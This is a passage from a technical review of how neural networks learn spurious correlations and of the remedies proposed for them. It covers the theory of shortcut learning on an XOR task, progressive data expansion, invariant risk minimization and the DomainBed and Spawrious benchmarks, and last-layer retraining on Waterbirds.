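$$\mathbb{E}[y x_3] = (1 - \lambda) - \lambda = 1 - 2\lambda, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y x_1] = \mathbb{E}[y x_2] = 0.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, while neither core input is correlated with the label on its own. The product $x_1 x_2$ would predict the label perfectly, but with $d = 100$ it is one of 4,950 possible pairs, and a linear classifier cannot use it. The spurious feature is therefore easier to find early in training, even though it is less informative.

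The network has $p$ neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x).$$

Four neurons are enough for XOR. Two have positive output weights $a_j$ and respond when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and two have negative output weights and respond when $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree. At the start, every $w_j$ has a random direction and a small length $\theta$, and every $a_j$ is $\theta$ or $-\theta$. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers together by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss. They use a fresh batch of examples at every step and never repeat an example, so the results don't depend on memorizing the exceptions.

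### The phases of training

Let $w$ be the weight of one neuron on $x_3$, and $a$ its output weight. While the network's outputs are close to zero, and if the neuron's small weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are ignored, the average updates are

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda\right) a, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda\right) w,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The factor is half of $1 - 2\lambda$ because a neuron responds to only half of the inputs.

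The first phase aligns the signs of $w$ and $a$. At the start, $w$ has a random sign and is typically smaller than $a$ by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. If the signs differ, $a$ soon pushes $w$ through zero. Each neuron then responds more strongly when $x_3$ has the same sign as its output weight, which pushes the network's output towards the sign of $x_3$.

Now $w$ and $a$ reinforce each other, and both grow exponentially at the rate $\tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.05, they double about every 35 steps. After a number of steps proportional to $\log\log d$ divided by the learning rate, $w$ outweighs everything else in the neuron, and the prediction equals $x_3$ for nearly every input.

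The weights on the core inputs grow too, but more slowly at first. A neuron can detect the product $x_1 x_2$ only because its response has a bend at zero. The core inputs can switch the neuron on or off only when the rest of the weighted sum is close to zero. This is rare when the core weights are small, so their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

In the last and longest phase, growth of the shortcut slows down. Majority examples now have a margin of about $\gamma$ and minority examples a margin of about $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is half the average of $w^2$ over the neurons, because only about half of them respond to any one example. With $\sigma(\gamma) = 1/(1 + e^{-\gamma})$ and learning rate $\eta$, each step changes the shortcut weight by about

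$$\eta\, w \left(1 - \lambda - \sigma(\gamma)\right).$$

For $\lambda = 0.01$, the bracket is 0.49 when $\gamma = 0$ and 0.11 when $\gamma = 2$. The same large margins suppress the core feature, as in gradient starvation, because majority examples contribute to the core feature's gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$. Minority examples still have a large loss, but they are only a fraction $\lambda$ of the data.

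### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 3.2 concerns a network trained for a number of steps roughly proportional to $\log d$ divided by the learning rate. With probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$, for a large constant $C$, its accuracy satisfies

$$\text{majority accuracy} \geq 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \leq d^{-C}.$$

As the dimension grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0, matching a model that outputs $x_3$. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that this kind of network learns XOR from about $d$ times a power of $\log d$ examples when there is no spurious feature.

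The theorem requires that:

- the minority share $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$;
- the batch size is much larger than $d \log^6(d)/\theta^2$;
- the width is much larger than $\log^5 d$ but at most a power of $d$;
- the learning rate and the starting weights are small, within stated limits.

The condition on $\lambda$ matters most because it requires the minority share to shrink as the dimension grows. The shortcut stops growing when $\sigma(\gamma) = 1 - \lambda$, which happens at $\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. The proof requires $\gamma$ to reach about $\log\log d$, which is possible only if $\lambda$ is below about $1/\log d$. The earlier phases do not require this condition.

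Even so, the network does not fail for lack of minority examples, because every batch contains far more than $d$ of them when $\lambda = 1/\log^2 d$.

The comparison with XOR alone is not quite exact. For moderately small starting weights, the theorem covers a training time shorter than Glasgow's by a factor of $\log\log d$. For very small starting weights, it covers the full time, but such weights probably slow the learning of XOR as well. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens if training continues.

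LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with 100 inputs, 10 neurons and $\lambda = 0.1$, using batches of 5,000 examples. As predicted, some shortcut weights crossed zero at the start, then all of them grew exponentially and levelled off, while the core weights stayed small. Taken literally at $d = 100$, the theorem's conditions would require more than 2,000 neurons and billions of examples per batch. The simulation therefore suggests that the mechanism also operates outside the range of the proof, but it doesn't test the theorem's rates.

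### When the minority keeps its share

In most datasets, the minority share does not shrink as the dimension grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary results for this case. In their simulations with larger values of $\lambda$, the shortcut weights grew and then partly declined, and several neurons learned the core feature at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although the shortcut neurons remained. Its neurons had split into two sets, one for each feature, and the core set was larger when $\lambda$ was larger.

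A simplified calculation for one neuron shows why the core feature can recover. Suppose the shortcut has reached its resting point, where the margin is $\gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. Each majority example then contributes to the gradient with a factor of $\lambda$, and each minority example with a factor of $1 - \lambda$. Weighted by the group sizes, the total is $(1-\lambda)\lambda + \lambda(1-\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. The core weight grows exponentially at the rate

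$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*.$$

For a core weight that starts at 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05, this gives:

| Minority share $\lambda$ | $\gamma^*$ | Growth rate $R$ | Steps until the core weight overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 11,400 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 1,690 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 370 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 660 |

By this calculation, a strong spurious correlation delays learning of the core feature but does not prevent it. The last row shows a limit of the calculation. Nearly balanced data should make XOR easier to learn, but the calculation ties the neuron's output weight to its shortcut weight, so the whole neuron fades when the shortcut does. The calculation also puts both features in one neuron, so it cannot explain why the simulated networks separated them.

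These results bear on two remedies. Just Train Twice treats the mistakes of a briefly trained network as likely minority examples, so it assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first. The theory supports this assumption for XOR, even with a constant $\lambda$, and implies that stopping before the shortcut dominates would be too early. Deep Feature Reweighting refits only the last layer, so it assumes that the network has learned both features. Only the simulations support this second assumption. Under the conditions of Theorem 3.2, the core weights stay close to their random starting values, so a new last layer would probably have little to use.

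The proof covers a two-layer network with inputs of $\pm 1$, fresh data at every step, and one feature of each kind. This setting is far from training on photographs, where the network sees each image many times and several cues overlap.

### How relative complexity sets the speed

The XOR task fixes the complexity of both features. The experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already varied feature complexity. Their features include parities, which are products of $\pm 1$ inputs. XOR is a parity of two inputs, up to sign, and $x_3$ is a parity of one.

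For a spurious parity of $s$ inputs and a core parity of $c$ inputs, they compare the initial gradients on the two sets of inputs. Up to a constant factor, the ratio of the spurious gradient to the core gradient is

$$(1 - 2\lambda)\, n^{(c-s)/2},$$

where $n$ is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, $s = 2$, $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is about 80. Every additional input in the core product makes its initial gradient weaker by another factor of $\sqrt{n}$, whereas the strength of the correlation enters only through $1 - 2\lambda$.

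Once relying more on the spurious feature would no longer lower the loss, the gradient for the core feature falls to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without a spurious correlation. This factor is the $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ from the single-neuron calculation divided by $\tfrac{1}{2}$, its value when the data are balanced ($\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$). The gradient is 64% of normal at $\lambda = 0.2$, 36% at 0.1 and 4% at 0.01. A simpler spurious feature delays learning of the core feature more because the gradient starts to shrink earlier.

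The experiments mostly agree. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 neurons on fresh data and counted the epochs until the predictions closely matched the core feature. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially. The minority share made little difference until it fell below about 20%, when training time rose sharply. Even at 1%, the networks trained on fresh data eventually learned the core parity perfectly, whereas many runs with a limited training set never did.

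They also found separate core and spurious neurons, before LaBonte and Muthukumar did. For photographs, they refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 to predict either the bird or the background, and counted the neurons with large weights for each. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons had large weights for the bird, 72 for the background, and only 6 for both. This small overlap is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because two randomly chosen sets of these sizes from the layer's 2,048 neurons would share about 5.

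The spurious feature also stayed in the network after it had learned the core feature, unless the correlation was weak. The logistic loss explains this. Let the core feature contribute $\gamma_c$ to every margin, and let the spurious feature add $\gamma_s$ in the majority group and subtract it in the minority group. When $\gamma_c = 0$, the loss is smallest at $\gamma_s = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best value of $\gamma_s$ falls toward half of that, so for $\lambda = 0.1$ it goes from 2.20 toward 1.10. (This limit follows from the loss function of Qiu and colleagues, although they write that the value goes to zero. The four-point example of Nagarajan and colleagues has the same limit.) The shortcut therefore shrinks relative to the core feature, but removing it completely never minimizes the loss.

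The network does not reliably learn the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new input, so that learning the early terms helps with the later ones. When the core and spurious staircases were of similar complexity, the network learned both at once. In that case, the examples it misclassified early in training were a poor guide to the minority group. The overlap between the inferred and true groups (intersection divided by union) stayed below 0.5, and giving the inferred examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened with stacked photographs in which cats and dogs were the core feature and trucks and automobiles the spurious one.

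On the stacked images, pretrained networks were much less sensitive to the complexity of the spurious feature and the strength of the correlation than networks trained from random weights. The theorems all assume that training starts from random weights, so they may be less accurate for the usual practice of fine-tuning a pretrained network.

### Progressive data expansion

If early training has such a large influence, removing the spurious correlation only at the beginning might help. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached this idea through a different two-layer model in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*. Each input consists of three patches in random order: a core pattern of strength $\beta_c$, a spurious pattern of strength $\beta_s$, and noise. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same filters to every patch, and it cubes each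 filter's response.

Neither pattern is more complex than the other, but the spurious one is stronger. Let $u_s$ and $u_c$ measure how well a filter matches the two patterns. Early in training, they grow at rates proportional to

$$\beta_s^3 (1 - 2\lambda)\, u_s^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta_c^3\, u_c^2.$$

The squared terms make each match grow faster as it improves, so a moderate difference in rates soon becomes extreme. In the paper's simulated data, $\beta_s = 1$, $\beta_c = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, so the first coefficient is 120 times the second. If both matches start equal, the core match has grown by less than 1% by the time the spurious match rises sharply. By Theorem 2.2, the network has learned the spurious pattern and hardly any of the core pattern by the end of the early phase.

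Nearly balancing the groups would not solve the problem. With these strengths, the spurious coefficient is still 2.5 times as large as the signal's when the minority makes up 49% of the data. At exactly 50%, the two groups' contributions cancel, so the spurious pattern is not reinforced at the start of training.

The method that Deng and colleagues built on this analysis, progressive data expansion, requires group labels for the training set. It works as follows:

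1. Subsample the training set to groups of equal size, which leaves 224 images for Waterbirds and 5,548 for CelebA.
2. Train on this balanced set for a fixed time, which was 140 passes for Waterbirds.
3. Add a few randomly chosen examples from the rest of the training set at regular intervals, and continue training on the enlarged set. For Waterbirds, they added 10 images every 10 passes and lowered the learning rate.
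4. Keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. "Balanced subset" means ordinary training on the balanced set alone.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 (97.1) | 45.0 (94.8) | 58.2 (92.2) |
| Balanced subset | 86.9 (89.2) | 86.1 (91.3) | 64.7 (83.7) |
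| Group DRO | 86.7 (93.2) | 86.3 (92.9) | 69.4 (89.6) |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3 (92.4) | 91.0 (92.0) | 71.5 (86.3) |

Progressive data expansion had the best worst-group accuracy of the four methods on every dataset, and on Waterbirds it needed about a tenth as much training as group DRO. But its lead over group DRO depends on which group DRO results are used for comparison. Sagawa and colleagues' earlier, tuned group DRO was about one point better than progressive data expansion on Waterbirds and two points worse on CelebA.

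Most of the gain over ERM comes from the balanced start, after which worst-group accuracy was already 86.0% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA. The reported training times imply that the best Waterbirds network came after only about five expansions, when the training set had grown from 224 images to roughly 270 of the 4,795 available. The lower learning rate may matter as much as the new images. When Deng and colleagues kept the original learning rate during the expansion, worst-group accuracy was 85.4%, no better than before.

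They credit momentum, a running average of past gradients that many optimizers add to each step. In their account, the average still points towards the core feature when the imbalanced data arrive. On Waterbirds, resetting the optimizer after the balanced stage made accuracy drop quickly. But on the simulated data, resetting the momentum lowered worst-group accuracy only from 93.0% to 92.5%, while adding all the remaining data at once lowered it to 74.2%. With the momentum setting they used there, a gradient's influence falls below 1% after 50 steps. A simpler explanation for the simulated data is that the filters already match the core pattern, and the squared growth then favors it.

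### When imbalance helps

These analyses all imply that imbalance slows learning of the core feature. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task where the opposite happened. The input is a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest integer is odd or even.

The experiments used small transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained on 16,384 sequences for 15,000 epochs. Each transformer had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads (the components that select which positions to read) per layer. A run counted as a success if, at any recorded point, the network correctly answered all of 2,048 test sequences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows the success rate over 30 runs for each setting.

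| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The one-layer networks behaved as expected from the theories above. With two layers, balanced data gave the worst results. The two-layer networks typically learned the shortcut first, then the true rule after a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs.

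Chou and Hoang explain this by shortcut saturation. Once the network fits the majority examples through the shortcut, the gradients from those examples nearly vanish, and the minority examples provide most of the remaining training signal. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, they expect the gradient from the minority examples to be at least 9 times as large as the gradient from the majority. They measured a ratio of about 9 in one-layer, one-head networks and 17 in two-layer, two-head networks.

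This explanation is incomplete. They averaged the gradient separately over each kind of example, but the majority has 9 times as many examples, so the two groups contribute gradients of equal size when the ratio between these averages is 9. By the formula of Qiu and colleagues, the total gradient towards the core feature would be only 36% of its value with balanced data. Saturation can explain why the network eventually stops relying on the shortcut, but not why it does better than a network that never had a shortcut to learn.

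The relation between the two features may be more important. The largest integer is one of the five in the sum, so a network that learns the shortcut must learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, which the true rule also requires. With balanced data, no single number carries any information about the label. Measurements inside the networks fit this explanation. When the shortcut was strongest, the attention heads of the successful two-layer networks already encoded odd and even well, while those of the networks trained on balanced data did so poorly. In the XOR task, by contrast, learning $x_3$ does not help the network learn $x_1$ and $x_2$.

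A variant with three labels supports the same conclusion. The label was the sum's remainder when divided by 3, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder. Two-layer, two-head networks never succeeded when the shortcut was right a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. They succeeded in 90% of runs when it was right half the time. They also succeeded in 93% of runs when it was right only 15% of the time, which is far enough below chance that the shortcut still carries information about the label.

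The two predictions therefore conflict over whether balancing the data helps, and the answer depends on whether the network can learn the core feature from balanced data alone. In the XOR task it can, so a spurious correlation only delays learning. In the task with sums, the two-layer networks mostly could not, and the shortcut helped them learn it. When Chou and Hoang made that task easier by using only the integers from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all 10 runs with balanced data, so imbalance could not raise the success rate.

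Their success measure is also generous because it counts networks that later return to the shortcut. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached perfect accuracy at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later reverted. A second layer was also not always an advantage. When the label was the remainder of the sum and the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, a one-layer network had the highest success rate, 50%. The evidence still favors balancing on Waterbirds and CelebA, where pretrained networks can learn the core feature from a few hundred or a few thousand balanced images.

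## Invariant risk minimization and its test against ordinary training

Group DRO and reweighting require someone to identify the spurious feature and record its value for every training example. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using the source of each example instead, which is often easier to get. Photographs may come from different countries, cameras or years, and each source is called an environment. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is unstable, while cows look the same in both. Training usually shuffles all the data together, which discards the information about where each example came from.

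Unlike a group in the sense used so far, an environment contains both majority and minority examples, and nobody has to know which are which.

### The objective and its practical version

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for features for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. Let $\Phi$ turn an input into features, let $w$ be a classifier that uses these features, and let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

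$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

This is a two-level problem, because checking the condition for one choice of $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier in each environment. For the squared and logistic losses, the condition means that the average label for given feature values is the same in every environment.

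Suppose that an image's color matches its label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. The best logit for a classifier that uses only color has size $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ in the first and $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4$ in the second, so no such classifier is best in both. If shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, the best logit for a classifier that uses only shape has size 1.1 in each, so shape satisfies the condition.

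Minimizing the loss of the worse environment, as group DRO would with environments as its groups, does not have this effect. Predictions from color are wrong at most 20% of the time in either environment and predictions from shape 25% of the time, so color is still the better predictor even in the worse environment.

The two-level problem is too hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

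$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, which outputs a logit, and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1. The derivative is zero when scaling all logits slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. If the network uses only color, no logit size makes the derivative zero in both environments.

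IRMv1 is weaker than the original objective in two ways. A finite $\lambda$ allows some violation of the condition. More importantly, IRMv1 compares the network only with rescaled copies of itself, whereas the original compares $w$ with every possible classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that a single number is enough if the classifier is linear, but left open whether the restriction to linear classifiers would allow unsuitable features.

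### Colored MNIST

They tested the method on Colored MNIST, the digit task that Pezeshki and colleagues later used for spectral decoupling. Since a quarter of the labels are flipped, a classifier that ignores color has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. The color disagrees with the label in 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. The first and last rows below are calculated, and the others are averages over ten runs.

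| Classifier | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 85% | 10% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on color, and IRMv1 scored within about six points of a network trained without color. But the label noise makes the digit a noisy core feature, so this is not an easy task in the sense of Nagarajan and colleagues. Color predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so IRM loses training accuracy by avoiding it.

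The comparison also favored IRMv1. Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's hyperparameters partly by accuracy in the test environment but chose ERM's arbitrarily, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*.

### How many environments does it take?

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, which has one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines what happens with more than one spurious feature. In its model, each example has core features and $d_e$ spurious features, all Gaussian with means that depend on the label. The relation between the label and the spurious features varies across $E$ environments. The learner sees a transformation of all the features that loses no information, and has unlimited data from each environment.

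Suppose the transformation and $\Phi$ are linear. If the number of training environments, $E$, is larger than the number of spurious feature dimensions, $d_e$, every useful solution that meets the IRM condition ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features meets the condition and has a lower loss than the best classifier without them, so IRM selects the wrong solution.

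IRM can accept a combination of spurious features, as an example with two features and two environments shows. Both features have variance 1. Their means for the positive label are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for the negative label. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has a mean of 3 for the positive label and a variance of 2 in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, so IRM accepts it. If both correlations reverse when the model is used, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third environment with means of 1 and 1 would rule out the sum, and no other combination of the two features would pass in all three.

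Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

Their second result covers nonlinear features and the penalized version of the objective. They construct a predictor that uses only core features when an input is close to the training data and behaves like ERM otherwise. In high dimensions, nearly all examples from an environment lie within a certain distance of its mean, so the predictor almost never behaves like ERM during training. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of that distance, it differs from the ideal predictor on at most 4 training examples in a million, and its penalty is close to zero. In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, it matches ERM on nearly every example. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it is almost always wrong.

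This proves that a low penalty does not guarantee invariance, but leaves open whether gradient descent would find such an odd predictor. Gradient descent evidently did not find one on Colored MNIST.

### Errors that cancel

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that can occur with few spurious features and an ordinary network. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, digit and color, each $+1$ or $-1$, and used the squared loss with unlimited data. With the original proportions, requiring the derivative in IRMv1 to be exactly zero gives the right answer. They then changed the proportions so that the digit disagreed with the label in 10% of examples, and the color disagreed with it in 20% of examples in one environment and 25% in the other.

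Among the predictors with zero penalty, the one with the lowest training loss now uses color. The table shows its output for images whose digit points to $+1$, next to the average label of those images. Because these averages differ between the environments, no predictor that distinguishes the colors meets the original IRM condition. The best predictor that meets it ignores color and outputs 0.8 for all of these images.

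| Color | Output | Average label, color wrong in 20% | Average label, color wrong in 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with the digit | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| disagrees with the digit | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The output is too high in the first row and too low in the second. For the squared loss, the derivative in the penalty is the average of (output − label) × output, and the two errors cancel in this average in both environments. Rescaling the outputs therefore wouldn't reduce the loss, although a different classifier on the same outputs would.

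When the color is wrong in 90% of test examples, the loss is 0.38 for this predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the original IRM objective. All three predictors follow the digit when it conflicts with the color, so they have the same accuracy, and their losses differ because of their confidence. Adding environments does not help if the color is wrong less than 28% of the time in each one.

The failure was milder in trained networks. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM on images with these proportions, but a clearly lower loss on images with the original proportions.

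Making $\lambda$ very large doesn't solve the problem either, because real samples never match the true proportions exactly. In another example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of digit and color by at most half a percentage point. Only a predictor that always outputs zero still had zero penalty in all three.

### DomainBed

Many other methods train on several environments, often called domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ERM. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST and the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method for each held-out environment and repeated the whole study three times,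 training 45,900 networks in total.

They also varied how they selected the model, choosing either the network with the best validation accuracy in the training environments, which is realistic, or the one with the best accuracy in the test environment, which shows what better selection might achieve. The table gives test accuracy in percent for four methods, including CORAL, which penalizes differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the features.

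| Method | All datasets, selected on training environments | Colored MNIST, selected on training environments | All datasets, selected on test environment | Colored MNIST, selected on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 52.0 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 69.1 | 57.6 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain from these too. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that later studies found similar patterns on other benchmarks.

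IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared when models were selected realistically, by their accuracy on validation images from the two original training environments. A network that uses color gets about 85% on these images, and one that ignores it gets at most 75%, so this method favors the networks that IRM is supposed to avoid.

The 52% figure is also an average over three choices of test environment, and accuracy differs widely among them. When the environment with reversed colors is the test set, a network that relies on color scores 10%. When that environment is part of the training data, color matches the label only about half the time overall, so even ERM should learn the digit and approach 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is about 53%, close to the 52% figure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022)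 reports this pattern for its baseline methods. Adding another environment with mostly reversed colors brought the baselines' worst accuracy much closer to their median, so a more varied set of environments can matter more than the training objective.

### Spawrious and the kind of shift

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Spawrious*, using a benchmark devoted to spurious backgrounds. They used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one task, 97% of bulldogs in the first training environment are in the jungle and 3% are on a beach, while in the second environment 87% are in the jungle and 13% are on a beach. The other breeds have their own main backgrounds in the same proportions. In the test set, every bulldog is in the mountains, where most of the training dachshunds were. Three tasks follow this one-to-one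 design. In three many-to-many tasks, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and swap them with the other two breeds in the test set.

With a ResNet-50, ERM averaged 70.16% accuracy over the six tasks, the lowest of six methods. IRM averaged 71.94%, and CORAL was highest at 77.46%. The ranking changed with the smaller ResNet-18, where IRM came last at 60.57%, behind ERM at 63.09%. Lynch and colleagues chose the final tasks partly by how well ERM did on them, which may have put ERM at a disadvantage.

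Differences in the kind of shift could explain much of the disagreement with DomainBed. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes the usual distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the test inputs are of a kind that training did not cover, such as sketches after photographs. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from training changes or reverses. Six of the seven DomainBed datasets mainly have diversity shift. Their environments differ in style, but style is probably only weakly related to the label, so removing an unstable correlation gains little. Spawrious is designed to reverse a correlation. *OoD-Bench* (2021), which measured both kinds of shift in existing datasets, found that most methods do not do equally well on both. But a correlation shift does not guarantee that specialized methods outperform ERM. According to the summary of the OoD-Bench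 results in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022), only a couple of methods beat ERM on each kind of shift.

Colored MNIST also has a correlation shift, but all nine methods tied on it under realistic selection. The results probably differ from those on Spawrious because the core feature in Colored MNIST is noisy. In Spawrious, a dog's breed is visible whatever the background, so a network can ignore the background without losing validation accuracy. All methods scored 98–99% on data like the training data, and selecting by validation accuracy did not penalize the robust ones.

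A simpler explanation for IRM's small gain on Spawrious is that the background meets IRM's condition. Lynch and colleagues expected the change from 97% to 87% to reveal the correlation as spurious. But in both environments of the one-to-one tasks, each main background occurs with only one breed, and the shared background occurs equally often with all four. The frequency of each background changes, but the probability of each breed given the background does not. The pairs of backgrounds in the many-to-many tasks also meet the condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors. CORAL compares the distributions of features, so it can respond to a change in frequency alone.

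### New results on text

The most recent direct test gave IRM the kind of environments its theory requires. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the fixed features of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They used three datasets of book reviews, news articles and film plots, and created spurious correlations in three ways: by making the cue depend on the label, by giving the cue and the label a shared hidden cause, and by biased sampling. The strength of the correlation differed between two training environments, and its direction was reversed in the test set.

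IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. The largest gain, from 14.7% with ERM to 72.8% with IRMv1, was in classifying film plots as thrillers or romances, where inserted words matched the label 70% or 90% of the time in training and never in the test set. Even a small difference between the environments helped, and a larger one usually helped more.

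Another test used real biographies to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. Gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and never in the test set. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.35% to 78.78%. Accuracy at separating attorneys from paralegals was still worse than guessing, at 47.1%, compared with 8.4% for ERM.

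Building these environments required knowing each person's gender. That information would also have made group DRO or subsampling possible, but Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with either. The evidence for IRM is weaker when the environments are already present in the data. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on MultiNLI in which IRM helped little when the environments were text genres, and more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

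The penalty weight must also be chosen carefully. One test added actors' names to film reviews so that one name usually appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. With $\lambda = 100$, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Across all test conditions combined, ERM scored 73.9%, IRMv1 with $\lambda = 10$ scored 74.5%, and IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ scored 70.4%.

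Training only a linear layer may also have helped IRM. The predictor constructed by Rosenfeld and colleagues uses core features near the training data and switches to spurious ones elsewhere, which a linear layer cannot do. A fully fine-tuned language model might be able to do this, but Grunenwald and colleagues leave that case to future work.

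## Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO, spectral decoupling and IRM all change how the whole network is trained. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that this is often unnecessary, because ordinary training already produces the features that a robust classifier needs but the final linear layer weights them badly.

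### Birds on a grey background

Their first experiment used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training pictures | Original test pictures | Birds on grey |
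|---|---|---|
| 95% of birds on their usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| All birds on their usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Half of the birds on each background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The training images for the network in the second row included no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The network misclassified most of the images in its worst group, yet it recognized birds on a grey background about as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the core feature but that the background outweighed it.

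The last row calls for some caution, because a low score on the original pictures doesn't prove that a network relies on a spurious correlation. A network trained on grey pictures had no spurious correlation to learn, yet it scored only 75.2% on the original pictures, presumably because its training pictures contained no scenery. The comparison with the balanced network is better evidence, because both networks were trained on real backgrounds.

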